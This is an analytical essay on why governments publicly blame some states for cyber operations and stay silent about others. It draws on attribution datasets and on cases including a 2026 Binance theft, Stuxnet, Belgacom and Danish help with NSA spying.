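# Political selectivity in public cyber attribution and what it implies for accusations about AI projects

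## How governments publicly blame other states for cyber operations

Public attribution means openly naming the party responsible for a cyber operation, such as a theft over a computer network or an attack that disables machines. It is official when a government does it through its own channels. *Official Public Political Attribution of Cyber Operations* (Rupp and Paulus, 2023), a study for the German think tank Stiftung Neue Verantwortung, dates the first American case to May 2014, when the Department of Justice charged five Chinese military hackers with spying on US companies. More governments have since begun making public attributions, including some that had been accused themselves. In June 2023, Russia's Federal Security Service accused the US National Security Agency of compromising thousands of Apple phones to spy on Russian diplomats.

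Western governments have aimed most of their accusations at Russia, China, Iran and North Korea. They have not done the same for their own operations or those of their friends. The best known of these is Stuxnet, the malware that wrecked Iranian uranium centrifuges and that most experts attribute to the United States and Israel. Selectivity here means naming one party and not another for comparable conduct that the accuser knows about equally well. It arises when officials who know or strongly suspect who was responsible decide what to do with that information, and it has little to do with whether investigators can identify the culprit. Selectivity may affect whether anyone believes the accusations, and whether states hold back from the conduct they condemn. The same worry now extends to artificial intelligence, where governments and companies have begun to accuse one another of dangerous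 or dishonest development.

### From forensics to accusation

Technical attribution links an intrusion to a known cluster of activity, using traces the intruders leave behind, such as malware, server addresses and working habits. Analysts give these clusters labels such as APT28 (APT stands for "advanced persistent threat", a skilled and usually state-run hacking group). Political attribution assigns the operation to a state. Rupp and Paulus stress that forensic traces alone cannot do this. The traces point to a group, and linking that group to a government takes intelligence reporting and some geopolitical judgement.

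Legal attribution is narrower. It treats an act as a state's own under the law of state responsibility, so the state must answer for any breach of international law. This covers acts by the state's own organs and by outsiders who act on its instructions or under its direction or control. A government can be quite sure who paid the hackers and still prefer not to make a legal case.

A government that has concluded which state was behind a cyber operation can keep that to itself. It can also summon an ambassador, deliver a formal protest or expel diplomats without saying anything publicly. Or it can disclose the operation without naming the state. Scott Morrison, as Australia's prime minister, told the public that a "sophisticated state-based cyber actor" was targeting Australian organisations but did not say which state. In 2019 Reuters reported, citing five unnamed people, that Australia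 had concluded that China was behind a hack of its parliament, but an anonymous leak is not an official accusation. Rupp and Paulus think public attributions are probably only a small share of the political attributions that states make.

### The Binance theft

A recent case shows how fast the whole sequence can run. On 29 October 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, most of it within about 20 minutes. *Binance CEO says ‘months-long campaign’ led to $6.3 billion theft* (Greig, 2026), published by the news site The Record, summarises Binance's account. According to that account, an engineer downloaded malicious software along with a popular AI coding tool in June. The security team caught the infection and replaced the machine, but the intruders had already learned useful information about the development team. In September they approached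 another engineer with a fake job offer, and at the second interview they had the engineer download an "assignment" containing malicious code. By 20 October they were moving to other devices. On 29 October they reached the internal service that signs transfers and began emptying the wallets.

Private firms named a culprit first. On the day of the theft, TRM Labs, an American company that traces cryptocurrency, attributed it "with high confidence" to TraderTraitor, which it described as North Korea's elite hacking unit. The head of Chainalysis, a rival tracing firm, thought the same group was probably responsible. When the Associated Press asked Binance about North Korea, a spokesperson said only that the company was working with law enforcement to confirm who the criminals were (Associated Press, 2026, *Blockchain intelligence firms link North Korea to $6.3B hack on Binance*).

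The US government took two days to blame North Korea for the Binance theft. On Saturday 31 October the FBI issued a cyber alert stating that North Korea "was responsible for the theft". Radcliffe quotes the full sentence in *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft*, and it contains no qualifier such as "probably" or "we assess". The alert also had a practical purpose, because the FBI listed the addresses where the North Korean group TraderTraitor was holding the money and, with the Secret Service and the tax authority's investigators, urged exchanges to block transactions from them (Greig, 2026, *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft*).

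Investigators can name a state within hours mostly because earlier work has already tied the group to a government. In *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025), the FBI blamed North Korea and TraderTraitor for the February 2025 theft from the exchange Bybit. Once the United States has made such a link, anyone who recognises the group's methods can name the government too. This speeds up attribution, but it also makes private and official findings less independent than they look. TRM based its judgement partly on the similarity to earlier thefts, including Bybit, so an error in the older attribution would carry over into the newer one, though nothing suggests such an error here.

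North Korea denied the finding. Kim Yo Jong, the leader's sister, called it an "absurd" attempt to damage the country's image and accused the United States of taking stolen cryptocurrency for itself. The Korea Times' *N. Korean leader's sister blasts FBI's crypto theft probe as 'political provocation'* (2026) reports that a South Korean official thought the statement unusual and could not predict its effect on a possible summit between Kim Jong Un and Donald Trump. Binance published its own findings on 3 November, after the denial, and by then it also blamed North Korean hackers.

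### The channels

Rupp and Paulus collected 164 official accusations made between May 2014 and May 2023 by the United States (109), Germany (32), Australia (17) and Japan (6). They found that the four governments used what they call technical channels more than any other kind. These are alerts, advisories and intelligence reports written mainly for the people who defend networks. Governments still use them regularly. In March 2026, for example, the FBI issued an alert about Russian intelligence services targeting accounts on commercial messaging applications.

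Political channels attract more attention. A foreign minister issues a statement, a spokesperson reads one out at a press conference, or a government answers a question in parliament. These statements are aimed at the accused state, the public at home and other governments, and often include a demand. When Germany blamed Russia in 2021 for Ghostwriter, an operation against members of its federal and state parliaments, the Foreign Office urged Moscow to stop immediately and said it had already raised the matter privately.

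Indictments and sanctions also attribute operations to states, and among the four countries only the United States used them to make new accusations. They require more precision than a minister's statement because a prosecutor has to charge someone in particular. American indictments have named individual military units, such as Unit 61398 of the Chinese army.

Governments can use these tools together or years apart. *Guidance on the North Korean Cyber Threat*, an advisory from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, cites two official documents for the 2014 attack on Sony Pictures: an FBI statement from December 2014 and a September 2018 criminal complaint against a programmer working for the North Korean regime. About a third of the American accusations that Rupp and Paulus studied went out through several channels at nearly the same time.

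Governments also increasingly make accusations jointly. In a statement published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the United States, Japan and South Korea promised to keep imposing sanctions on North Korean hackers. A state may take part in a coordinated accusation, endorse one afterwards, or support another state's accusation without making its own assessment. A long list of signatories is therefore more reliable evidence of political backing than of independent confirmation.

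### Who decides

Germany and the United States have both published a few details about how they reach these decisions. Rupp and Paulus describe the position as of 2023.

In Germany, the Federal Foreign Office leads the attribution process. Any of the ministries involved can start it, either after an incident in German networks that seems to come from abroad or because another state has asked Germany to join an accusation. The intelligence services and the cybersecurity agency collect technical information while the Foreign Office consults allied states. The Foreign Office then drafts a proposal on whether and how to respond politically, including whether to say anything in public. The Foreign Office, the Interior and Defence ministries and the Chancellery decide by consensus, so any one of them can apparently block a public accusation.

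In the United States, the Cyber Response Group, a National Security Council committee chaired by a White House official, handles public attribution. Its members include the State, Treasury, Defense, Justice, Commerce, Energy and Homeland Security departments, the FBI, the CIA and the NSA. Its written mandate includes considering "the policy implications for public messaging" after a significant incident, and it can refer hard cases to more senior officials. Indictments are a partial exception, because the White House does not know whether prosecutors are preparing one and may be warned only shortly before it becomes public. The administration can, however, tell the Treasury to prepare sanctions.

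In both capitals, diplomats take part before the government names a state, and in Germany they lead the process. A public accusation is an act of foreign policy, so it makes sense not to leave it to forensic analysts. But the diplomats' involvement means that the same process can produce different results for two operations with equally good evidence.

### What goes into the decision

Florian Egloff and Max Smeets, in their article *Publicly attributing cyber attacks* (2021), set out a framework for this choice. They begin with the goal. A government may want to mark some conduct as out of bounds, to deter a repetition, or to warn potential victims, and these aims favour different channels and different amounts of detail. Four factors then enable or constrain the naming:

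- **Intelligence.** How good is the evidence, and what would the government lose by revealing that it has it? An accusation can tip off the accused and close the very access that produced the finding.
- **Severity.** A larger or more visible harm makes silence harder to defend and justifies more effort.
- **Geopolitical context.** This covers relations with the accused state, the positions of allies and whatever else is under negotiation.
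- **What follows.** A government has to consider what it will do after the accusation, and what the accused may do in return.

By these measures, the Binance theft was close to an ideal case for naming the state responsible. The loss was a record. Much of the trail ran across public blockchains, so the FBI could publish addresses without obviously exposing a secret source, and exchanges could act on the accusation that weekend. Only the possible summit weighed against naming, and the FBI did not wait long.

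Egloff and Smeets want governments to weigh the possible damage of public attribution case by case, and do not think that more of it is always better. This is sensible advice for a single government. But a government that follows it will normally treat some similar operations differently, for reasons it considers sound, while outsiders see only whom it has named.

### What the United Nations asks of accusers

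International rules do little to narrow this discretion. In a 2015 report, a UN group of governmental experts set out eleven voluntary norms for state conduct in cyberspace, which the UN's member states then accepted. Under norm (b), which covers attribution, states should consider "all relevant information" after an incident, including the larger context of the event, the difficulty of attribution and the nature and extent of the consequences. The experts also noted that accusations of wrongful acts against states "should be substantiated", and that an operation's origin in a state's territory or infrastructure may not be enough alone to attribute it to that state.

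A further expert report in 2021 added some detail, such as the incident's scale and the results of consultations between the states concerned. Rupp and Paulus still find that the norms leave governments ample room to decide how they communicate an accusation. More importantly for selectivity, norm (b) does not require governments to treat like cases alike. Its reference to the "larger context" may even help a government that wants to take diplomacy into account. Regine Grienberger, Germany's cyber ambassador, has said that the German process applies norm (b) because it considers foreign and security policy and involves the relevant authorities.

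Governments also interpret "substantiated" in their own ways. Several have indicated that international law does not require them to publish evidence. The United States took that position in 2021 but, according to Rupp and Paulus, added that accusers should, where feasible, give enough evidence for others to cross-check the claim.

Technical advisories often contain real detail about malware and servers, but political statements seldom do. Germany once referred to "reliable findings" without elaborating, and Australia cited advice from its intelligence agencies in a third of its public statements. The usual reason for withholding evidence is to protect sources, which is a serious concern. Rupp and Paulus add that a government that publishes strong evidence once may feel bound to produce it every time.

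Governments rarely state how confident they are in an accusation, although the American intelligence community has had definitions for confidence levels since 2018. High confidence means "beyond a reasonable doubt with no reasonable alternative". Moderate confidence means that the evidence is clear and convincing, with only a circumstantial case for anyone else. Low confidence means that more than half the evidence points one way but important gaps remain. Japan once called it "highly likely" that the Chinese government was behind the group APT40. Australia did not give an explicit confidence level for any of its 17 accusations.

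Some official texts do not clearly name the state responsible. In March 2023, German and South Korean agencies issued a joint warning about a hacking group called Kimsuky. They addressed its sponsorship only in a footnote, where they wrote that members of the IT security community regularly link the group to North Korean intelligence. The United States had attributed Kimsuky to North Korea two and a half years earlier. Readers could not tell from the warning alone whether the German and South Korean governments doubted the link or preferred not to assert it themselves.

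## What counts as selective attribution, and how it can be measured

A government can be selective without ever making a false accusation. Each accusation may be accurate while the whole set of them misleads.

That separates selectivity from several other faults. An accuser that honestly names the wrong state has made an error. One that names a state it believes to be innocent has fabricated the charge. In a false flag operation, the deception comes from the attackers, who plant traces that point to someone else. A lopsided record does not prove selectivity. If one country's services carry out ten times as many destructive attacks as another's, an even-handed accuser will name that country about ten times as often.

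A government's silence about an operation is selective only if it has spoken out about comparable conduct and knew as much about both cases. A foreign ministry that denounces an attack on a power grid and ignores quiet spying on an embassy has not necessarily treated like cases differently. But states disagree about which conduct is comparable. The first American charges, in 2014, concerned spying "for commercial advantage", which US officials have long treated as worse than spying for national security, but an accused state need not accept that distinction.

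A fair comparison requires equal knowledge, because nobody can fairly blame a government for silence about an operation it never detected or had only a hunch about. Governments probably announce only a small share of what they know, so every government will leave some comparable operations unnamed. A useful test of selectivity is whether the culprit's identity explains which ones.

### Allies, oneself and rivals

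One of the three kinds of selectivity is exempting allies, which means staying silent about a friendly state's operation, as Western governments have about Stuxnet. Another is exempting oneself, which means condemning others for what the accuser also does. The United States, for example, charged seven Iranians in 2016 over attacks on American banks but has never officially acknowledged any part in Stuxnet.

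Sparing a rival means withholding an accusation because it would be inconvenient to make. Both governments and companies do this. In February 2026 the American security company Palo Alto Networks exposed a global espionage campaign without tying it to China, because it feared retaliation against itself or its clients, according to two people cited by Insurance Journal (2026).

These habits affect the statistics differently. Exempting allies makes the public record more lopsided, while sparing rivals makes it less lopsided and can partly hide the exemption of allies if we only compare totals. Exempting oneself barely affects the totals, because no government publishes a list of its own secret operations to compare with its accusations.

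### Who gets named

The annex to the study by Rupp and Paulus lists the accuser and the accused for each of the 164 official accusations they examined. The table below covers 145 of these, namely all the German, Australian and Japanese accusations from May 2014 to May 2023, and the American ones up to 23 February 2022, the day before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

| Accuser | Russia | China | North Korea | Iran | Total |
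|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States (to 23 February 2022) | 27 | 19 | 30 | 14 | 90 |
| Germany | 20 | 9 | 1 | 2 | 32 |
| Australia | 12 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 17 |
| Japan | 0 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| Total | 59 | 34 | 34 | 18 | 145 |

None of the 145 accusations was against any other state. Several entries, most of them German, name only a hacking group such as APT28. The table lists those under the state that governments usually link to the group. CISA also keeps standing threat overviews for the same four countries.

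The totals count announcements, not operations. When a government uses several channels at once, Rupp and Paulus count each one separately. On 15 April 2021 the White House, the State Department, the Treasury and a group of security agencies each publicly blamed Russian intelligence, which makes four entries. A single statement about a long campaign counts once, and later confirmations do not count. Much of the high US total for North Korea reflects how US agencies published their findings. On 14 February 2020 they released seven separate reports on seven pieces of North Korean malware.

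The accusers also differ in whom they name. Japan named only its neighbours China and North Korea, while Australia aimed 12 of its 17 accusations at Russia. These totals could mean that each country names the states that attack it most, or the states it is most willing to confront.

*Strategic Publicity?*, a Stanford thesis (Lee, 2021), covers a longer period, compiling the US government's attributions to other states from 2010 to 2020. Lee found that these attributions came through four distinct channels rather than a single policy process: technical, criminal, official policy and unofficial policy. Relations between Washington and the accused state, American domestic politics and earlier attribution by private companies had no systematic effect on when accusations came out. In two cases Lee studied closely, Iran's Operation Ababil and Russia's Dragonfly 2.0 campaign, the circumstances of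 the agency involved influenced the timing.

This is good evidence against the idea that diplomats carefully time every accusation. It is much weaker evidence about selectivity, because Lee studied the timing of accusations that the United States eventually made. An operation that officials never mention has no announcement date, so an ally they chose never to accuse would not appear in the data.

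*Cyber Diplomacy through Official Public Attribution* (2025), a Bar-Ilan University study, covers official attributions from 2000 to 2023 and draws on the European Repository of Cyber Incidents (EuRepoC), a research database led by the University of Heidelberg. According to Rupp and Paulus, in August 2023 the database held 259 incidents that the victim's government or another state body had attributed. *Cyber Diplomacy* argues that repeated accusations, such as those after Iran's 2022 cyberattack on Albania, can build a common practice of condemning certain behaviour. If so, repeated omissions presumably matter too, because other states learn from them whose behaviour will draw no comment.

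EuRepoC's *Attribution Tracker* covers attributions from 2022 onwards, including those made by companies. Actors in the United States make the most, and the majority of attributions point to China, Iran, North Korea and Russia. Within the European Union, the largest share comes from Slovakia because a large cybersecurity company is based there. Such figures therefore partly reflect where the investigators are.

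*2025 Cyber Activity Balance* (Rottinger, Bendiek and Hemmelskamp, 2026) gives EuRepoC's most recent annual figures. EuRepoC recorded 179 operations against targets in the EU in 2025, down from 211 the year before, and 480 against targets elsewhere, down from 583. It attributed 34 operations in 2025 to China, only 4 of which hit EU member states. The researchers think China may be showing restraint towards the EU, but also that missing disclosures and attributions hide many of China's victims. One reason is that investigators often describe a Chinese campaign as a whole, so an operation against a very large number of organisations can enter the database as one item.

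### Why the totals do not prove bias

The number of times a government names a state depends on three quantities:

*names published = operations carried out × share detected and traced × share announced*

Selectivity depends only on the share of attributions that governments announce. The datasets above record the announced ones, and nobody outside the intelligence services has reliable figures for the rest.

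A government can announce far more operations by rivals than by allies even if it applies the same rule to both. Suppose its rivals run 400 operations, investigators trace half of them, and the government announces 40% of those traced, or 80. Its allies run 40 operations, and investigators trace a quarter of them, or 10. At the same 40% rate, the government would announce 4 allied operations.

Now suppose it publishes none. If the announcements are independent of one another, the number of names roughly follows a Poisson distribution, and the chance of seeing none is e^(−*m*), where *m* is the average. For an average of 4, that chance is about 2%. A record of 80 names to none would then be fairly strong evidence that the government treats its allies differently.

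But if the allies had run only 10 operations and everything else stayed the same, the 40% rule would predict 1 allied name, and the chance of seeing none would be 37%. The public record would still be 80 to none, but it would be very little evidence of bias. Better concealment has the same effect as fewer attacks. If the allies ran all 40 operations but investigators traced only one in twenty, the rule would predict 0.8 names, and a government with no bias would publish none about 45% of the time.

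By the same arithmetic, if the four governments in the table had applied one rule to everybody, a result of 145 to none would have had less than a 5% chance unless they knew of fewer than about one allied operation for every 50 by the four accused states. This rough limit is too strict, because many of the announcements overlap. If they represent only half as many independent decisions, the limit is about one for every 25.

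It is hard to say whether the real ratio is lower than that. Allies probably attack each other's networks less often, and their operations may be mostly quiet espionage, which governments seldom denounce whoever is responsible. But a government may learn of an ally's operation through intelligence cooperation, without having to trace it.

Governments also publicly attribute cyberattacks on other countries. In February 2020, Australia and the United States blamed Russian military intelligence for cyberattacks on Georgia. So when a government stays silent about an ally's operation, the fact that it hit another country does not fully explain the silence.

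### What never reaches the public record

*Contested public attributions of cyber incidents and the role of academia* (Egloff, 2020) gives two operational and three structural reasons why the public picture of cyber conflict is skewed. The first operational reason is that attackers usually hide their tracks, and sometimes only they know that an attack has happened. The second is that victims often keep quiet, either to avoid alerting the intruder or to protect their reputation.

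The first structural reason is that security companies see only the attacks that their products and customers expose them to, investigate only some of these, and publish only some of what they find. Most of these companies are based in Western countries, and Egloff writes that they rarely reveal Western operations, partly because of their customers and partly because of politics. Chinese companies such as Qihoo 360 have begun to report more on attacks inside China, which may make public reporting slightly less one-sided.

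Victims also have very unequal access to investigators. Wealthy organisations can pay for an investigation, and prominent political targets attract companies that want to show off their skills. Most other victims never deal with an investigator.

Egloff's remaining structural reason is that governments have political incentives to publish some findings and withhold others. Of the five reasons, only this one amounts to selectivity by governments. The other four mostly reduce the number of operations that anyone traces or hears about, but they can still skew official accusations because governments sometimes cite commercial reports as evidence. A minister could apply the same standard to every case they receive and still name mostly rivals, because few of those cases involve friendly states.

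### What security companies publish

Maschmeyer, Deibert and Lindsay, in *A tale of two cybers*, measured part of this problem. They collected 700 public reports on targeted hacking from 2009 to 2018. Threat-intelligence firms, which investigate intrusions and the groups behind them, wrote 629. Independent research centres such as Citizen Lab, a university group that studies digital threats to civil society, wrote the other 71.

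The researchers suspected that firms use public reports largely as advertising. If so, firms would favour clever techniques, rich or famous victims and notorious attackers, and would neglect attacks on activists, journalists and charities, who can seldom afford their services. The data fit this prediction well. Only 82 of the commercial reports (13%) discussed a threat to civil society, and 22 (4%) made it their main subject. Only 8 tracked attacks with commercial spyware, surveillance software that companies sell to governments, although Citizen Lab had found infrastructure for it in 51 countries by 2018.

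Reporting on APT28, a group the United States has tied to Russian military intelligence, shows a similar pattern. Only 15 of 57 commercial reports on the group mentioned civil society. Yet in 2016 the security firm SecureWorks found that civil society made up 36% of the targets in one of the group's email campaigns.

When commercial reports tied an attack on civil society to a state, they named China 18 times, Russia 11 times and Iran 6 times, together 88% of the total. The other five attributions were to Vietnam (3), North Korea (1) and Lebanon (1).

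The independent centres attributed six campaigns to China, Russia and Iran, and eleven to other governments: three to Ethiopia, three to Mexico, and one each to Bahrain, Kazakhstan, Kuwait, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. The firms attributed no campaigns to these seven governments, several of which are American security partners.

This looks like an exemption for friends, but the evidence is not conclusive because the numbers are small and the independent centres have their own bias, since they look for attacks on civil society. Maschmeyer, Deibert and Lindsay acknowledge this, and also that China, Russia and Iran may really be the main culprits. They describe their count as a "hoop test", meaning that a bad result would have refuted their theory, but a good one does not rule out other explanations. Commercial incentives alone could also produce much of the pattern, because an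 Ethiopian dissident is unlikely to become a security firm's customer, whatever the firm thinks of the Ethiopian government.

Yoffe, Matania and Sommer (2025), in *The rise of responsible behavior*, tested more directly whether companies exempt their own side. They examined Western security companies' reports on Western hacking groups between 2010 and 2022 and found that the reports became fewer and less detailed. In their view, geopolitical considerations increasingly influenced the companies' decisions. This is probably the best statistical evidence that companies protect friendly governments, though Western agencies may also have become better at hiding, which would also reduce the number of reports.

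### Operations that were known but not named

A documented case in which a government knew who was responsible for an operation and did not say so publicly is better evidence than any of these totals. The first two terms of the equation are known, because the operation took place and somebody traced it, so only the decision not to announce it needs explaining.

A convincing case that a government attributed selectively needs good evidence of what the government knew, such as a leaked document or testimony from officials. It also needs a comparison, preferably an operation of similar seriousness that the same government did attribute at about the same time. It should also rule out ordinary reasons for silence, such as a secret source that an announcement would have exposed.

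Australia offers a partial example of selective attribution. In December 2018 it publicly blamed hackers acting for China's Ministry of State Security for stealing commercial secrets. In 2019 it made no official accusation over the hack of its parliament, which it had reportedly also traced to China. Breaking into a parliament is hardly less serious than stealing trade secrets, so severity does not explain the difference. The example is only partial because the evidence of what Australia knew comes from anonymous sources, and because Australia may have stayed silent to protect intelligence.

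The Palo Alto case is clearer on what the accuser knew. Insurance Journal reports that a draft of the company's report connected the hackers to Beijing and the published version did not. Outsiders rarely see government drafts. The main limitation of relying on cases is that they come to light only when somebody leaks, talks or declassifies information, so they can show that a government has been selective but not how often.

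## Stuxnet and other operations that Western governments left unnamed

No government has acknowledged making Stuxnet, although it is probably the best documented covert cyber operation. Officials and former spies have been describing it to reporters since 2012.

### What Stuxnet did at Natanz

Natanz is an Iranian plant where thousands of centrifuges spin uranium gas to concentrate the isotope that reactors and bombs need. Its control computers had no internet connection. The New York Times article *Obama Order Sped Up Wave of Cyberattacks Against Iran* (Sanger, 2012) traces the plan to sabotage the plant to 2006, under President George W. Bush, and gives its code name as Olympic Games. The first step was a "beacon", a small program that mapped how the computers ran the centrifuges and sent the results to the National Security Agency (NSA). The NSA and an Israeli military unit, Unit 8200,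 then wrote the worm, a program that copies itself between machines. The Americans tested it on centrifuges of the same design, which Libya had surrendered in 2003. The tests destroyed at least one centrifuge, and officials laid out its rubble on a White House conference table near the end of Bush's term.

People with access to the plant, some unknowingly, carried in the early versions of Stuxnet on thumb drives. *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5 rev. 1* (Institute for Science and International Security, 2013) describes one version that was apparently active by late 2007. It secretly closed valves in 6 of the 18 groups of centrifuges in one part of the plant.

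A later version changed the centrifuges' speed. *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (Albright, Brannan and Walrond, 2010) describes how the code raised the motors' drive frequency from its normal 1,064 hertz to as much as 1,410, about a third faster, for 15 minutes. The code then restored normal operation and waited about 27 days before lowering the frequency towards 2 hertz for 50 minutes. The cycle began again after another 27 days. The code also switched off the safety controls that would have alerted the operators, and Sanger reports that it sent the control room signals showing normal operation. The Iranians blamed their own equipment and fired people. They came to distrust their instruments so much that they posted staff inside the plant to radio back what they saw.

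Albright and colleagues found that Iran had replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010, more than ordinary breakage would explain. They thought Stuxnet was a reasonable but not certain explanation. Sanger's sources also describe losing nearly 1,000 centrifuges, but they date the loss to the summer of 2010. If these are the same machines, one of the dates is wrong. The earlier date fits better with the account of Ali Akbar Salehi, then head of Iran's atomic agency, who said in November 2010 that "Westerners" had sent the virus more than a year earlier.

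The officials Sanger interviewed also disagreed about how much the sabotage achieved. The Obama administration estimated internally that it had delayed Iran's programme by 18 months to two years, while other experts were more sceptical. Iran kept stockpiling enriched uranium throughout, according to a think-tank analysis summarised in Dawn's *Stuxnet rattled Iran but atom work goes on* (2011).

### How outsiders learned who was responsible

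The worm escaped in the summer of 2010, when an engineer left Natanz and connected an infected computer to the internet. A programming error let the code spread around the world. According to Sanger, Barack Obama asked his advisers whether to shut the programme down, then ordered the attacks to continue. Vice President Joe Biden blamed the Israelis for the error, but it remains unclear who introduced it.

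Security researchers could now take the worm apart and see what it did, but their forensic work reached no conclusion about who had written it. Sanger's attribution came from 18 months of interviews with current and former American, European and Israeli officials, none of whom would let him use their names. The Washington Post published a similar account, also based on what officials said. Small Wars Journal's *Stuxnet was Work of U.S. and Israeli Experts* (2012) reproduces the openings of both articles.

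Iran first denied that Stuxnet had hit its enrichment plants, then admitted finding the worm and claimed to have contained it. President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad conceded that the attackers had caused problems for "a limited number of our centrifuges".

The Dutch newspaper de Volkskrant later reported how the worm got into Natanz. According to NL Times' *Netherlands played crucial role in sabotaging Iran's nuclear program* (2019), the newspaper's first article said that an agent of the AIVD, the Dutch intelligence service, had smuggled it in. The article also said that Germany had supplied technical details of the Siemens control systems, and that Britain and France had contributed in unknown ways.

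At the time, the newspaper believed the agent was an Iranian engineer. In January 2024 it identified him instead as Erik van Sabben, a Dutch engineer who died in a motorbike crash near his home in Dubai two years after the 2007 mission. Dutch News' *Dutch engineer carried out Iranian nuclear sabotage* (2024) reports that the newspaper spoke to dozens of people, including 19 from the Dutch services, and concluded that the Dutch government knew nothing of the mission.

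How much the AIVD knew is less clear. Wouter Scherpenisse, a researcher quoted in Erasmus School of Law's *The Stuxnet Operation*, says Van Sabben himself may not have known what he was planting. Scherpenisse treats the AIVD's active participation as an assumption. He thinks its leaders would very probably have told ministers if they had known.

### Official silence in Washington and The Hague

When Sanger's article appeared, the United States had only recently acknowledged developing cyberweapons and had never admitted using one. American officials told him that Flame, a spying program found on Iranian officials' computers, was not part of Olympic Games, but they declined to say whether the United States had made it.

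A criminal case came closest to official confirmation. In November 2012 investigators questioned James Cartwright, a retired general who, according to Sanger, had helped present the idea of the programme to Bush. The charge against him, the US Department of Justice's *United States of America v. James E. Cartwright*, states that the investigators showed him quotes from Sanger's book, "a number of which contained classified information", and that he falsely denied being the source of any of them. Cartwright pleaded guilty in 2016, and Obama pardoned him in January 2017, as The Intercept's *Obama's Pardon of Gen. James Cartwright Is a New Twist* (2017) reported. The government has therefore confirmed that the book contained real secrets, but it did not specify which passages were secret, and the book covers more than Stuxnet.

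In July 2025 a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives held a hearing to mark 15 years since Stuxnet's discovery. In its preview of the hearing, CyberScoop could still cite only "independent reports" for the American and Israeli role.

Dutch ministers have given unusually detailed replies when refusing to comment on Stuxnet. In Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Karabulut (SP)* (2019), a record of parliamentary questions, Foreign Minister Stef Blok declined to discuss any Dutch involvement or to say whether Stuxnet had broken international law. Iran's foreign ministry had also asked the Netherlands about the story, and the Netherlands replied that the publications were the journalist's responsibility. After the 2024 article, the government added that it could never comment on reports about intelligence operations, "correct or incorrect" (Tweede Kamer, 2024, translated from Dutch).

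Stuxnet is a clear case of the United States exempting itself from public attribution. Its president personally approved the attacks, so the government knew who was responsible. In 2014, the FBI publicly blamed North Korea for an attack on Sony Pictures that caused no physical destruction on the scale of Stuxnet's. Some lawyers and officials think sabotaging an illicit nuclear programme is a different kind of act, but the American government has never openly made that argument about Stuxnet because it has never admitted to the operation.

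The case against other Western governments is weaker. If de Volkskrant is right, Germany, Britain and France knew at least part of the plan, so their silence protects them as well as their allies. Governments that first learned of Stuxnet from the newspapers have no findings of their own to withhold.

Other American operations have come to light in the same way. Defense One's *The Cyberwar Information Gap* describes a similar attempt against North Korea's nuclear programme, made at about the same time. The malware never reached the computers that controlled the centrifuges, and nobody reported the attempt until 2015. When the New York Times later reported on cyberattacks on North Korean missile launches in 2016, it agreed to leave out some details after consulting the office of the director of national intelligence.

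### Belgacom

The hacking of Belgacom is a harder test of how Western governments treat one another, because Belgium is an ally of Britain and both were members of the European Union at the time. Iran, by contrast, is an adversary of the countries that attacked it.

Belgacom, now called Proximus, is Belgium's largest telecoms company, and the state owns about half of it. The intruders' main target was a subsidiary that carries mobile calls for operators in other countries, including some in the Middle East. Belgacom filed a criminal complaint in July 2013. Investigators from the police, the domestic secret service and military intelligence soon judged the attackers highly skilled and well funded (The Intercept, 2018).

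The public learned in September 2013 that GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, had probably hacked the Belgian telecom company Belgacom. The evidence came from documents that Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, had leaked and the German magazine Der Spiegel published. Belgium's prime minister, Elio di Rupo, promised "the appropriate steps" if a foreign country's high-level involvement was confirmed, according to Dawn's *Belgian probe implicates Britain in phone spying* (2018). Britain declined to send GCHQ's director to a European Parliament hearing on the affair, citing its policy of not commenting on intelligence matters (letter in Statewatch's *Belgacom downplays UK hacking allegations at EU hearing*). When The Intercept (2015) reconstructed the operation from the leaked files, GCHQ again declined to comment, insisting only that its work was legal and proportionate.

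Belgian federal prosecutors submitted a confidential report in 2018 after a five-year investigation. According to leaks summarised in South China Morning Post's *British spies ‘hacked Belgian telecoms firm for minister’*, the report found that British spies had probably been inside the network for at least two years on the instruction of British ministers. The hackers reportedly shut down the operation within minutes of its discovery. The Home Office is said to have refused the prosecutors' request for help, saying that cooperating could endanger Britain's "sovereignty, security and public order".

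The Brussels Times' *British intelligence hacked Belgacom then sabotaged investigation* reports that the prosecutors' office eventually confirmed that it regarded British intelligence as the main actor, and added that GCHQ had tried to sabotage the inquiry. Of all the cases here, this comes closest to an official attribution against an ally, because a state body named a foreign agency based on its own investigation.

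But Belgium filed no charges that would have set out the evidence. Prosecutors had reportedly advised the justice minister to drop the case because they lacked admissible evidence against particular people, according to a Brussels Times article quoted in Intel Today's *Belgium — State-Owned Telecom Giant Hacked by British Intelligence* (2018). The same article predicted that the two governments would handle anything further in private. Belgium's National Security Council was due to discuss the report, but di Rupo's public "steps" do not seem to have followed.

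American prosecutors indict foreign officers who will probably never appear in court. The Belgian prosecutors may have faced a stricter standard, which could explain why they brought no charges. A stricter standard for prosecutors would not explain the Belgian government's silence, because a foreign minister can make a statement without admissible evidence.

### American interception with Danish help

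In May 2021 the Danish broadcaster DR and several other European news organisations reported that Denmark's military intelligence service had helped the NSA spy on politicians in neighbouring countries. The Danish service had investigated the matter itself in 2014 and, according to The Independent, concluded that the NSA had used their cooperation to eavesdrop on leaders and officials in Germany, France, Sweden and Norway. DW reported that the surveillance ran from 2012 to 2014.

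So the Danish service had a written finding about an ally's conduct for about seven years before the public heard of it. Outsiders seldom get such direct evidence of what an agency knew. But the Danes had taken part in the operation, so naming the NSA would have meant admitting their own role.

The German and French leaders did complain in public. According to The Independent, President Emmanuel Macron said after speaking with Chancellor Angela Merkel that such spying was "not acceptable between allies" if the reports were true. Merkel agreed that the US and Danish governments owed them answers.

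Whether this counts as naming depends on how much an accuser has to assert. Macron and Merkel identified two allied countries at the highest political level, which is more than most victims of allied spying have done. But Macron's condemnation was conditional and rested on press reports instead of a French or German finding. He put a question to the Americans and Danes without declaring them responsible. The previous section's count of official accusations, which covers every German one up to May 2023, includes none against the United States or Denmark.

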